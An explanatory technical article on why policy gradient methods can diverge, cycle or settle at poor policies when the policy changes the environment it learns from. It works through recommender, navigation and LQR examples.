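# Policy gradient instability when the policy changes the dynamics it is trained on

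## What policy gradient methods assume about the environment

Policy gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and observing the rewards that follow. A policy gradient method runs a decision rule with adjustable numbers for a while, estimates how a small change in each number would alter the total reward, and adjusts the numbers to try to increase it. Engineers use these methods to train robot controllers, recommender systems and language models.

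The standard theory of policy gradient methods assumes that the environment's rules stay the same while the program learns. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as the classic framework of the field and gives cases that fall outside it: recommendations change how a population behaves, traffic routing changes where the congestion is, and opponents in a game adjust to the learner. The effect on learning in such cases depends on where the assumption enters the mathematics.

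### The vocabulary, through a recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a production recommender at YouTube trained with REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm. Such systems choose among millions of items for billions of users, but a much smaller recommender is enough to introduce the terms.

The state s describes the user at the moment of a decision, including details such as recent viewing and current mood. The action a is the video that the system recommends. The reward r(s,a) is a number, such as the minutes watched. The policy π(a|s) chooses actions by assigning a probability to each video in each state, and its parameters θ are in practice the weights of a neural network. The transition law P(s'|s,a) gives the probability of each next state s' given the current state and action, so here it describes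 how a video changes the user. The states, actions, rewards and transition law make up a Markov decision process (MDP). The closed loop is the system that the policy and the environment form by acting on each other.

Running the policy produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards. The trajectory's return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a minute watched ten sessions from now counts about a third as much as one watched today. The learner tries to maximise J(θ), the expected return.

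One more quantity recurs throughout the theory. The occupancy measure d(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which a policy visits each state and action:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to one, though some papers omit it. With it, the expected return is the average reward under d divided by 1 − γ.

### Why the transition law drops out of the gradient

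A change in θ alters the return by two routes. The policy picks different actions in each state, and those actions lead to different states later on. The second route looks like trouble, because the later states depend on the transition law, which the learner does not know. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the learner can compute the gradient anyway:

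∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ].

The policy gradient theorem averages over states and actions in proportion to the occupancy measure. Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy.

A few lines show why it holds. The probability of a trajectory is a product,

p = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …,

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Differentiating that sum with respect to θ removes ρ and every P, since neither contains θ, and leaves only the terms ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ). Because ∇p = p · ∇ log p, the gradient of the expected return is the average, over trajectories, of the return multiplied by those remaining terms. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the earlier rewards average out, and what multiplies each term is Q.

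Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, derives the same formula by differentiating the value of a state, then of the next state, and so on. Rawat also attributes the missing term to P being independent of θ. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the practical benefit as the ability to treat the world as an "unknown, non-differentiable source of samples".

The theorem assumes that the transition law and, less obviously, the reward function do not depend on θ. It also assumes that J has a gradient. Sutton and colleagues went on to prove that the gradient tends to zero under a method that combines it with a suitable approximation of Q and step sizes that shrink at the right rate. Their proof covers any MDP with bounded rewards, provided that the MDP stays fixed during training.

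Three situations that people readily confuse stand in quite different relations to these conditions.

### The law stays fixed and the policy changes which states occur

This is the ordinary case. Suppose an engaged user receives clickbait with probability θ and a documentary otherwise. Clickbait earns 1 and leaves the user bored for one session, which earns nothing. A documentary earns 0.6 and leaves the user engaged. With γ = 0.9 and an engaged user at the start, the expected return is

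J(θ) = (0.6 + 0.4θ) / (0.1 + 0.09θ).

Clickbait earns a higher immediate reward than documentaries, but it leads to more sessions in which the user is bored. A policy that shows only clickbait therefore has a return of 5.26, compared with 6 for one that shows only documentaries. At θ = 0.5, the derivative of J is −0.67.

The theorem gives the same answer without differentiating anything about the user. Under this policy the discounted number of visits to the engaged state is 6.90. In that state Q is 5.47 for clickbait and 5.57 for a documentary. Multiplying 6.90 by the unrounded difference, −0.0966, gives −0.67 again. The formula accounts for the effect of policy changes on the distribution of states because Q already includes the reward lost in bored sessions, although Sutton and colleagues remark that this effect "does not appear" in the formula.

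The training data can also change without any change in the law governing the environment. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) concerns a platform that boosts one category of content for a limited period. Users respond to videos that the old policy would seldom have shown them, and their responses enter the training data, so the recommender may follow a different policy after the boost ends. This can happen even if users' tastes stay the same, because the platform has learned about tastes it had not sampled.

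### The law stays fixed and the closed loop is unstable or chaotic

Let s now be the amount by which a user's appetite for football exceeds its usual level. Without extra football clips, the excess shrinks to 0.8 of itself by the next session. Each extra clip adds 0.5, and the policy recommends k·s extra clips, so the next excess is (0.8 + 0.5k)·s. With k = 0.3 the multiplier is 0.95 and the excess shrinks. With k = 0.6 it is 1.10 and the excess grows, although the user's dynamics are the same in both cases.

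Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, describe the general version, where s is a vector, the policy is a matrix K, the closed loop is s' = (A + BK)s, and the cost is quadratic in states and actions. In the football example, with a cost of s² per session, γ = 0.9 and k = 0.6, each term of the discounted sum is 1.21 × 0.9 = 1.089 times the one before, so the total is infinite and has no gradient. The convergence result of Sutton and colleagues does not apply here because it requires bounded rewards.

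Bounded rewards do not remove the difficulty. In a chaotic system, the distance between trajectories from two nearly identical states grows by an average factor g per step until they are as far apart as the system allows. (The logarithm of g is the maximal Lyapunov exponent, which is positive in chaotic systems.) Discounting shrinks the weight of each step by a factor γ. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) compared the two rates in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*. If γg is below 1, a small difference δ in the starting state changes the return by an amount at most proportional to δ. If γg is above 1, they could guarantee only a bound proportional to δ raised to the power −log γ / log g, which is less than 1. If the return does change that steeply at a point, it has no derivative there. They proved a bound of the same form for small changes in θ. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, γg exceeds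 1 when the distance between trajectories grows by more than about 1% per step.

One of their examples shows how steep this can be near an unstable equilibrium, even without chaos. The state doubles at every step until it hits a wall at −1 or 1, and the cost at each step is its distance from zero. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted cost is zero if the state starts at exactly zero. If it starts one millionth away, it reaches the wall in twenty steps and the total is about 1.4, out of a possible 10.

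The result limits what anyone can guarantee, but some chaotic loops still have a gradient. For example, if all states cost the same, J is flat whatever the dynamics. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured roughness in simulated control tasks. The objective looked smooth for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated the exponent at 0.43, where a differentiable function would give at least 1. Their plots show an objective too jagged for the derivative to be any guide at the step sizes examined, which is as bad for someone training a controller as having no derivative. The plots cannot establish that the derivative is missing, because they sum 1,000 steps and a finite sum of differentiable terms always has a derivative, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper.

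Policy gradients often work on such systems anyway. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024), in *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, attribute this to the randomness in the policy. A policy that adds Gaussian noise to its actions averages Q over nearby actions, and the average is smooth even where Q is jagged. The learner then optimizes this average instead of Q itself. With too little noise the average is still jagged, and with too much it can lose a narrow peak where the best policy lies, which is how they explain failures on quadrotor control. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, find a similar threshold for the sensitivity of returns. They propose learning the whole distribution of returns, which can vary smoothly even where single trajectories do not.

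### The law or the rewards change with the policy

In the clickbait and documentary example, users who see a lot of clickbait might grow wary of all recommendations, including documentaries. The reward for a documentary, previously fixed at 0.6, would then fall as θ rises. Because the reward function would depend on θ, the derivation above would no longer hold.

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) formalised this situation in general terms in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*. Deploying a policy π results in a transition law P_π and a reward function r_π, and the response map is the function from π to this pair. A setting is performative if deploying a policy changes the transition law, the reward function, or both. Besides recommenders, they mention self-driving cars, whose behaviour on the road may change that of pedestrians and other drivers.

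The software still runs normally when the policy changes its environment. It collects trajectories, averages ∇ log π times the return, and obtains a good estimate of the fixed-environment gradient, which takes the current transition law and rewards as given. *Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives the full gradient, which has additional terms for how the rewards and the transition law respond to the policy.

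Experimental evidence suggests that users respond to a policy itself, as well as to the videos it shows them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised experiment with 750 people and a custom music player. They controlled which songs the player recommended and varied what people believed about the algorithm. Participants who were told that it attended mainly to "likes" and "dislikes" used those buttons 1.9 times as much as participants who were told that it attended mainly to listening time. Behaviour therefore differed even though the state and action were comparable. The experiment changed beliefs in a laboratory, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't measure its strength on a live service. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model of a different response, in which users watch less of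 what the platform recommends to limit the drift in their own opinions.

Whether a given system violates the assumption of fixed dynamics depends partly on how the modeller defines the state. If a user's wariness builds up video by video within the trajectories that the learner records, the modeller can count it as part of the state. The dynamics of this larger system are fixed, so the ordinary policy gradient theorem applies. REINFORCE can then account for the wariness even if the policy has no access to it, because the recorded returns include the resulting loss of reward. Problems arise when the user's response falls outside those trajectories. For example, trust in a platform may erode over months while each trajectory covers an evening. Users may also respond to what they have read or heard about the algorithm, in which case the policy parameters θ affect them independently of the individual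 actions.

### Divergence, cycling and a poor resting place

Learning can go wrong in three ways that matter here.

The parameters may diverge, growing without bound, but this can also happen when training is working. The common softmax policy, which turns numerical scores into probabilities, needs infinitely large scores to choose one action with certainty, so its parameters grow even as it converges to the right action. Divergence is a failure when the policy approaches no good limit or when the return gets worse along the way.

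The parameters may follow a closed path (a limit cycle) instead of settling. For example, a platform might show more clickbait while users trust it, lose their trust, cut back, regain it and start again. Sampling noise also makes parameters wander around a resting point, which can look like a cycle on a plot of returns. Smaller learning steps and larger samples reduce the wandering, but a cycle in the average motion of the parameters persists.

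The parameters may instead settle at a policy worse than another within reach. Mandal and colleagues give a one-state example. A policy plays action a with probability θ and action b otherwise. Action a earns 1/2 − εθ and action b earns 1/2 + εθ, where ε is a small positive number. For every θ above zero, b earns more than a, so the fixed-environment gradient pushes θ down to zero, where the average reward per step is 1/2. At θ = 1/4, the average is 1/2 + ε/8. The learner therefore settles at a performatively stable policy, which is optimal in the environment it brings about, rather than the performatively optimal policy, which earns the most once the environment has responded.

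Ordinary policy gradient methods can also stop at poor policies, since the classical guarantee is only local. But for softmax policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, Rawat reports a proof that a fixed environment has no suboptimal local maxima, only plateaus where progress can be very slow. The example from Mandal and colleagues uses one of the simplest possible decision problems, and the method stops at a poor policy there entirely because the environment responds to the policy.

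### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these failures comes in several forms. A derivation identifies the terms that an algorithm omits, but not how large they are in any real system. Convergence proofs give guarantees under stated conditions, which usually include a bound on sensitivity (how much the environment changes per unit change in the policy). Mandal (2026) points out that such bounds are hard to verify. An impossibility result or counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it may need only one contrived environment to do so, so it gives little idea of how often the failure occurs.

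In a simulation, researchers write the response map, so they can compute the best policy and measure how far short of it the learner falls, but only for that response map. Training runs with neural networks test whether a predicted pattern persists under approximation and noise. They need a comparison run in a fixed environment, because neural-network training can oscillate even when the environment does not respond to the policy. Observations of deployed systems include real users' responses, but these are mixed with the effects of anything else that changed over the same period. Cen and colleagues note that a platform cannot easily separate what a user thinks of a video from what the user thinks the algorithm will do next.

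## The gradient when the environment responds, with worked examples

The proof of the policy gradient theorem drops the transition probabilities because they do not depend on θ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states this condition in the second of its five steps. In a performative setting, the transition probabilities do depend on θ, so they have to stay. The rewards may depend on it too, in which case a trajectory's return changes with the policy even if its states and actions stay the same.

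### Deriving the full gradient

Write P_θ and r_θ for the transition law and the reward function that a policy with parameters θ brings about. The probability and the return of a trajectory are then

p = ρ(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P_θ(s₁|s₀,a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P_θ(s₂|s₁,a₁) · …,

R = r_θ(s₀,a₀) + γ r_θ(s₁,a₁) + γ² r_θ(s₂,a₂) + …

J(θ) is the sum of p · R over all trajectories. Both factors now depend on θ, so the product rule gives two pieces:

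∇J(θ) = E[ R · ∇ log p ] + E[ ∇R ].

The second piece is the discounted sum of the reward gradients ∇r_θ. In the first piece, ∇ log p sums ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) and ∇ log P_θ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) over time steps. The policy terms behave as they do in a fixed environment, so γᵗQ(sₜ,aₜ) multiplies ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ).

The transition terms need slightly different bookkeeping, because ∇ log P_θ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) concerns the moment at which the environment picks the next state. By then the learner has already collected the reward for time t. That reward therefore averages out along with all the earlier ones. The reason is that probabilities add up to one, whatever θ is:

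Σ P_θ(s'|s,a) · ∇ log P_θ(s'|s,a) = Σ ∇P_θ(s'|s,a) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over s'. Any weight that is the same for every s' can come outside the sum, and it then multiplies zero. Only the rewards from time t + 1 onwards survive, and their expected value is γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁), where V(s) is the expected return from state s. Collecting everything gives

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Q(s,a) ∇ log π(a|s) + γV(s') ∇ log P_θ(s'|s,a) + ∇r_θ(s,a) ].

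The average weights states and actions by the occupancy measure, and next states s' by P_θ. The term with Q is the fixed-environment gradient. The term with V(s') is positive when a change in θ makes the environment move more often to states from which the return is high. The last term is the direct change in rewards.

These formulas assume that the environment responds smoothly. If users all leave a platform at once when clickbait passes some level, J jumps at that level and has no gradient there.

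Changes in the transition law can matter far more than changes of similar size in the rewards, because V(s') adds up rewards over the whole future. Basu and colleagues bound how much the environment's response can contribute to the gap in return between a policy and the performatively optimal one. Their bound multiplies the sensitivity of the transition law by an extra factor of γR/(1 − γ), where R is now the largest possible reward. At γ = 0.99, this factor is 99R.

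The full gradient also requires information that ordinary training does not collect. It depends on how the transition law changes near the current θ, but trajectories gathered under one policy only provide information about the law at that policy's θ. Algorithms that follow the full gradient must therefore either try different policies and observe how the environment responds, or assume a model of the response.

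### The weight on the transition term

Several papers differentiate the return with respect to the transition law and obtain the same weight, γV(s'). Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, differentiate with respect to a single transition probability P(s'|s,a). Without the bonus for randomness that they add to the reward, their derivative is the occupancy measure of (s,a), divided by 1 − γ, times (r(s,a) + γV(s')). The r(s,a) term does not affect the full gradient because it is the same for every s'.

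*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) contains a similar expression, with costs in place of rewards. The cost can depend on the next state, and it must stay in the expression when it does. *Sample-efficient Iterative Lower Bound Optimization of Deep Reactive Policies for Planning* (2022) instead differentiates with respect to the logarithm of a transition probability, which gives γV(s') with no extra reward.

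Basu and colleagues' performative policy gradient theorem has the same three terms, but it weights ∇ log P_θ(s'|s,a) by the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Both their December 2025 preprint and the February 2026 revision give the formula in this form. The advantage does not depend on s', so by the argument above the term averages to zero. Read literally, the theorem therefore accounts for how the rewards respond to the policy but omits the response of the transition law.

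A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a platform shows clickbait with probability θ, and every video of either sort earns 1. After each session the user comes back with probability 1 − θ/2 and otherwise leaves for good. The policy as a whole determines the chance of leaving, so the video the user has just watched makes no difference to it. With γ = 0.9, the return is

J(θ) = 1 / (0.1 + 0.45θ).

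At θ = 0.5 the return is 3.08 and its derivative is −4.26, so the platform would gain a lot by cutting back on clickbait. But the two actions are equally good in any given environment, so the advantage is zero for both. The rewards are also constant, so every term in the printed formula is zero. With the weight γV(s'), the transition term is the number of discounted visits (3.08), times 0.9, times the change in the probability of returning (−0.5), times the value of a user who returns (3.08). This equals −4.26, which matches the derivative.

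The appendix of Basu and colleagues suggests how the slip arose. Their derivation starts from the trajectory probability and correctly multiplies each ∇ log P_θ by the sampled return. At the last step they replace the return with an "advantage", which they define in two ways as if the two were equal. The first is Q(s,a) − V(s). The second, after correcting the sign of an exponent, is the sum of the sampled rewards that follow time t, minus the expected value of that sum given the state and action. This second quantity works as a weight on ∇ log P_θ because the sampled rewards depend on which s' occurred. But its average for any given state and action is zero, so it would make the ordinary policy term average to zero.

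| Weight | Average of the ∇ log π term | Average of the ∇ log P_θ term |
|---|---|---|
| Q(s,a) − V(s) | correct | zero |
| Later sampled rewards minus their mean given (s,a) | zero | correct |
| Sampled return minus V(s) | correct | correct |

The last row describes what their algorithm computes. At each step of each trajectory, it subtracts an estimate of V(s) from the return collected from that step on. Given s, a and s', the expected value of the result is r(s,a) + γV(s') − V(s). The terms r(s,a) and −V(s) do not depend on s', so their products with ∇ log P_θ average to zero, which leaves γV(s'). The estimator can therefore work even though the theorem above it is incorrect when read literally.

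In the clickbait example, the return from a session averages 3.77 when the user comes back and is 1 when the user leaves. Subtracting V = 3.08 gives weights of 0.69 and −2.08. The corresponding values of ∇ log P_θ are −2/3 and 2, and the probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, so the weight times ∇ log P_θ averages −1.38 per visit. Multiplying by 3.08 visits recovers −4.26.

The estimator needs the right formula for ∇ log P_θ. Basu and colleagues study environments in which P_θ(s'|s,a) is proportional to exp(θψ(s')), where θ is the parameter for that state and action and ψ(s') is a fixed number for each state. The derivative of log P_θ is then ψ(s') minus the average of ψ over all next states, weighted by their probabilities. The December 2025 version of their paper gives ψ(s')(1 − P_θ(s'|s,a)), which subtracts only the s' term of that average. If ψ is 1 for every state, θ has no effect on the transition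 probabilities, but this expression is still positive. Its average is not zero, so an implementation that used it would push the parameters in a spurious direction.

The wrong weight matters less for their convergence proof. The proof uses only an upper bound on the size of the transition term, and γV(s') satisfies the bound they use for the advantage.

### A learner that walks away from the best policy

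The example from Mandal and colleagues has only one state, so its transitions can't change and it isolates the effect of ∇r. The policy plays action a with probability θ, and the rewards are r(a) = 1/2 − εθ and r(b) = 1/2 + εθ. We use θ itself as the parameter and count reward per step, which omits the constant factor 1/(1 − γ).

The fixed-environment gradient is the difference between the two rewards as they stand:

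r(a) − r(b) = −2εθ.

The average reward per step, once the environment has responded, is

θ(1/2 − εθ) + (1 − θ)(1/2 + εθ) = 1/2 + εθ − 2εθ²,

and its derivative is ε(1 − 4θ). The difference between the two gradients is ε(1 − 2θ), which is exactly the average of ∇r: the reward for a falls by ε per unit of θ, the reward for b rises by ε, and the policy plays them with probabilities θ and 1 − θ.

The full gradient is zero at θ = 1/4, which is a better policy than θ = 0, where the learner ends up. At ε = 0.2, the reward per step is 0.525 at θ = 1/4 and 0.5 at θ = 0. At θ = 1/4, action a earns only 0.45 and action b earns 0.55, so a learner that treats the environment as fixed moves toward never playing a. Its gradient leaves out the effect of a on the reward for b, which stays above 0.5 only if the learner plays a some of the time.

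Suppose the learner starts at this best policy, with ε = 0.2, and adds the fixed-environment gradient to θ once per round. Its first step takes θ from 0.25 to 0.15. At the old rewards, the new policy would have earned 0.535, up from 0.525, but the rewards respond to the change and it earns 0.521. Two more steps bring θ to 0.09 and 0.054 and lower the actual reward to 0.515 and 0.510, although the learner estimates an improvement each time.

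The training curve is more confusing for a learner that starts at θ = 0.8 and takes smaller steps. Its reward starts at 0.404, climbs to 0.525 as θ passes 1/4, and then falls back towards 0.5. The optimiser applies the same update rule throughout, but on a plot of training progress the decline looks like a fault that developed late in training.

Chen and Huang note that, in general, stability is neither necessary nor sufficient for performative optimality. In this example, learning converges and loses only about 5% of the reward, but a small change in how the environment responds can prevent it from converging.

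### Steps that are too large for the response

Suppose that a navigation app sends each driver through a tunnel with probability θ and along a ring road otherwise. The ring road is always worth 1. The tunnel is quick when empty and slow when full, so it is worth 3 − 4θ. The difference between them is

r(a) − r(b) = 2 − 4θ,

which is a case of the more general c − kθ, with c = 2 and k = 4. The constant k is the sensitivity of the response. The two routes are equally good at θ = c/k = 1/2, so the app has no reason to move from there, and θ = 1/2 is performatively stable.

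Each update adds η times the fixed-environment gradient, where η is the step size:

θ_new = θ + η(c − kθ).

Subtracting c/k from both sides shows what happens to the error, meaning the distance from the stable policy:

θ_new − c/k = (1 − ηk)(θ − c/k).

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηk. The error shrinks if this multiplier is strictly between −1 and 1, so learning converges only if ηk is below 2. When ηk is between 1 and 2, the multiplier is negative, so the policy overshoots at every step, but by less each time.

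With k = 4, a step size of 0.4 makes the multiplier −0.6. Starting from 0.6, θ moves to 0.44, then 0.536, 0.478 and 0.513, and settles at 0.5. A step size of 0.6 makes the multiplier −1.4. From the same start, θ goes to 0.36, 0.696, 0.226 and 0.884. The next update would take θ below zero, so it stops at 0 and nobody uses the tunnel. The empty tunnel is now so attractive that the following update sends everyone through it, and θ then alternates between 0 and 1. The average value of a trip is 1 in one round and −1 in the next, compared with 1 in every round at the stable policy.

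All of this happens because the value of the tunnel depends on traffic. If it didn't, the difference in value between the routes would be constant, and the policy would move towards the better route and stay there, however large the steps.

Large steps are unsafe even with the full gradient. The average value of a trip is 1 + 2θ − 4θ², which peaks at 1.25 when θ = 1/4, and the full gradient is 2 − 8θ. This gradient changes twice as fast with θ as the fixed-environment gradient, so the largest stable step size is half as large. At η = 0.4, updates with the fixed-environment gradient converge, but each step along the full gradient multiplies the error by −2.2.

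Shrinking η always fixes this particular failure, but repeated retraining has no η because it optimises fully for each new environment. If θ is below 1/2, the tunnel is the better route, so retraining sends everyone into it. The next round sends everyone to the ring road. Proofs that retraining converges use a regularisation penalty to prevent such jumps by stopping the policy from choosing one action every time.

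The limit of 2 applies to a learner that adjusts θ directly. Most policy gradient methods adjust a softmax score instead. With two actions, this multiplies the gradient by θ(1 − θ), and it multiplies the effect of a score change on θ by the same factor. If the learner estimates the gradient of the average reward, a small error in the score near θ = 1/2 is then multiplied by 1 − ηk/16 at each step, so the stability condition becomes ηk < 32. Two learners with the same nominal step size can therefore differ in stability in the same environment.

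Noise makes the boundary hard to identify by watching θ. If the learner's estimate of the reward difference has independent errors with standard deviation σ, θ eventually fluctuates around the stable point with variance ησ² / (k(2 − ηk)). With k = 4, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, the standard deviation of θ is 0.125σ at η = 0.1 and 0.5σ at η = 0.4. At the larger step size the multiplier is negative, so θ also jumps from one side of the stable point to the other, which makes the fluctuations look even more like a cycle.

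### An environment that trails the policy

The tunnel fills as soon as the app changes its advice, but many environments respond more slowly. In a loan example from Basu and colleagues, a bank decides who gets credit, and the population's average credit score moves a fraction β of the way towards a level that depends on the share of applicants who receive loans. They call β the performative strength, but for a given policy every β above zero gives the same resting points, so β measures the speed of the response more than its strength.

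The same kind of delay fits the navigation app. Let x be the level of tunnel traffic that drivers currently experience. Each round it moves by α(θ − x), where α is between 0 and 1, and the difference in value between the routes is c − kx. The learner and the environment update together:

θ_new = θ + η(c − kx),

x_new = x + α(θ − x).

The stable policy is still θ = c/k, with x at the same value, but there are now two errors to track, one in θ and one in x. Small errors die out if both eigenvalues of the matrix that updates them have magnitude below 1. The determinant of this matrix, which is the product of the eigenvalues, is 1 − α + αηk. This is below 1 exactly when ηk < 1, and the other stability conditions hold for any positive η. The limit on the step size is therefore half what it was, and it is the same for every α, including α = 1, where traffic reflects the previous round's policy.

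The learner settled before with a step size of 0.4, but that gives ηk = 1.6, which is now too large. With α = 0.5, the errors grow by 14% per round, on average over a swing. The learner keeps sending drivers into the tunnel because the traffic reports are still good, and by the time they turn bad it is sending too many. If θ starts at 0.6 and x at 0.5, the policy first reaches 1 after 15 rounds. It then keeps swinging between the two extremes, and each full swing takes about seven rounds. At a step size of 0.2, the errors instead shrink by about 5% per round.

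When the learner measures matters more here than how slowly traffic responds. If the learner waits for traffic to take its step towards the new θ before measuring the reward difference again, the same calculation gives a limit of ηk < 4/α − 2, which is 2 at α = 1 and 6 at α = 0.5. A slow environment smooths out the learner's jumps, provided that each measurement is made after traffic has moved. With this order, the step size of 0.4 shrinks the errors by 29% per round.

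A modeller could include x in the state, as with the wariness of the recommender's users. Trajectories long enough to show the tunnel filling up would then give the correct ordinary gradient. The learner above goes wrong because it uses only the present value of each route.

### Responses that reinforce the policy

In the tunnel example, sending more drivers one way makes that way less attractive, and this pushes the policy back towards the stable point. Tastes can work the other way round. Suppose that listeners come to like whatever a music service plays them, so that

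r(a) − r(b) = k(θ − 1/2), with k above zero.

At θ = 1/2 the two genres earn the same, so every policy does equally well in that environment and θ = 1/2 is performatively stable. A learner that is exactly there stays there. But the update now multiplies any error by 1 + ηk, which is above 1 for every positive step size.

With k = 1 and η = 0.1, if a learner starts at θ = 0.51, its distance from 1/2 grows by 10% at each step, and it plays only genre a after 42 steps. With η = 0.01, this takes 394 steps. A learner that starts at 0.49 ends up playing only genre b. Both extremes are performatively stable and attracting, so chance differences in the starting point or an early run of noise determine which one the service reaches.

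Performative stability is a condition on a single policy in the environment it produces. Whether learning converges to that policy depends on how the environment changes when the policy is slightly different. For one parameter, let g(θ) be the gradient computed with the environment held fixed at the one θ produces. An interior stable point has g = 0. It attracts nearby policies for small enough steps if g decreases as θ increases through that point, and repels them at every step size if g increases. Proving that a stable policy exists, or that an algorithm stays there when started there, therefore doesn't show that learning will converge to it from nearby.

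Chen and Huang illustrate the difference with a simulation that has five states and four actions, in which the reward for an action equals the probability that the policy plays it. They started repeated retraining at the uniform policy, which plays every action with probability 1/4. All actions then earn the same reward, so the uniform policy is performatively stable, and retraining never changed it. Their own method started from the same policy and reached higher returns.

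Retraining began exactly on the uniform policy, so the run doesn't show whether that policy is attracting, but a short calculation does. Chen and Huang add a bonus for randomness with weight λ = 0.5. If each round of retraining finds the exact optimum, the next policy near the uniform one is, to a first approximation, a softmax of the rewards divided by λ, and each round multiplies a small deviation by 1/(4λ), which is one half here. The uniform policy is therefore attracting at their setting. With λ below 0.25 it would still be stable, in the sense that retraining that starts exactly on it stays there, but any small deviation would grow and move retraining away from it.

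Leaving a stable policy can be good or bad for the learner. The music example does not yet determine which, because it specifies only the difference between the rewards. If the two genres' rewards always average 1/2, the return per step is 1/2 + k(θ − 1/2)². The stable policy at θ = 1/2 then has the lowest return of any policy, and for k = 1 the learner improves from 0.5 to 0.75 by moving to θ = 0 or θ = 1.

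Now suppose that listeners also tire of monotony, and that both rewards fall by 2(θ − 1/2)². The difference between the two genres' rewards is unchanged, so the learner follows the same path. For k = 1, the return is now 1/2 − (θ − 1/2)². The policy at θ = 1/2 is now performatively optimal as well as performatively stable, but learning still moves away from it, and the return falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

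With more than one parameter, a learner can also circle a stable policy. Let a service choose between news and music in the morning and again in the evening, and let u and v be the amounts by which the morning and evening probabilities of news differ from 1/2. Suppose that people enjoy morning news less when there is plenty in the evening, so that the morning advantage of news over music is −kv. Suppose also that they enjoy evening news more when there was plenty in the morning, so that the evening advantage is ku. The service visits both times of day equally often, and its updates are

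u_new = u − ηkv and v_new = v + ηku.

The policy spirals outward around the point u = v = 0, and each step multiplies its distance from that point by √(1 + η²k²). At ηk = 0.1, a lap takes 63 steps and ends 37% further out. At ηk = 0.01, a lap takes 628 steps and ends 3% further out. Smaller steps therefore make the path closer to a circle, but the policy still never converges. Two separate learners can cycle in the same way, but this example has only one learner.

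If news gains in each period as much as music loses, the morning return changes by −kuv and the evening return by +kuv. These changes cancel, so every policy has the same total return. The full gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and a learner that followed it would stay where it started.

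## Proofs for systems whose laws stay fixed

Policy gradient training can fail even when the policy does not change the environment's dynamics. Control theory gives the most complete account of when this happens, because one of its problems, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), can be solved exactly. In LQR, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the cost is quadratic in both. An engineer who knows the dynamics can compute the best policy from an algebraic equation and compare it with the policy a gradient method finds.

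Fazel, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, take the dynamics to be x' = Ax + Bu, where x is the state and u the action, and both are vectors. The policy is u = −Kx, so its parameters are the entries of the matrix K, and the cost is

C(K) = E[ Σₜ (xₜᵀQxₜ + uₜᵀRuₜ) ].

The matrices Q and R are positive definite, so every nonzero state or action adds to the cost. The cost is averaged over random starting states, without discounting. The closed loop is x' = (A − BK)x. K is stabilising if every eigenvalue of A − BK has magnitude below 1, in which case the state shrinks towards zero and the cost is finite. All such K form the stabilising set, and the cost is infinite outside it.

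### A controller with one parameter

Suppose that x' = 1.2x + u, that each step costs x² + u², and that the state starts at 1. Without control the state grows by 20% per step. Under the policy u = −kx, each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − k, and the costs form a geometric series with the sum

C(k) = (1 + k²) / (1 − (1.2 − k)²).

The cost is finite for k between 0.2 and 2.2, and it is lowest, at 1.95, when k is about 0.79.

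At k = 0.25 the controller only just stabilises the system. The cost is 10.9 and the gradient is about −207, so gradient descent increases k. An update with step size 0.01 takes k to 2.32, where each time step multiplies the state by −1.12. The state now grows without bound, so the cost is infinite and there is no gradient to reduce k. A learner that measured the cost over 100 time steps would still get a finite number, about 260 billion, but the gradient of that sum is so steep that another update with the same step size would move k hundreds of billions below zero.

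A step of size 0.001 takes k from 0.25 to 0.457 instead and cuts the cost to 2.70. The largest safe step size depends heavily on where the learner stands:

| k | State multiplier | Cost | Gradient | Largest step size that does not raise the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 10.90 | −207 | 0.0082 |
| 0.457 | 0.743 | 2.70 | −6.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.45 | 1.96 | −0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | −0.3 | 3.57 | 5.7 | 0.20 |
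| 2.15 | −0.95 | 57.7 | 1,168 | 0.0017 |

A learner that keeps the step size at 0.001 needs roughly 400 more steps to come within 0.01 of the best k. An engineer who tuned the step size near the optimum might well choose 0.1, which works there but is about ten times too large at k = 0.25.

### Gradient dominance

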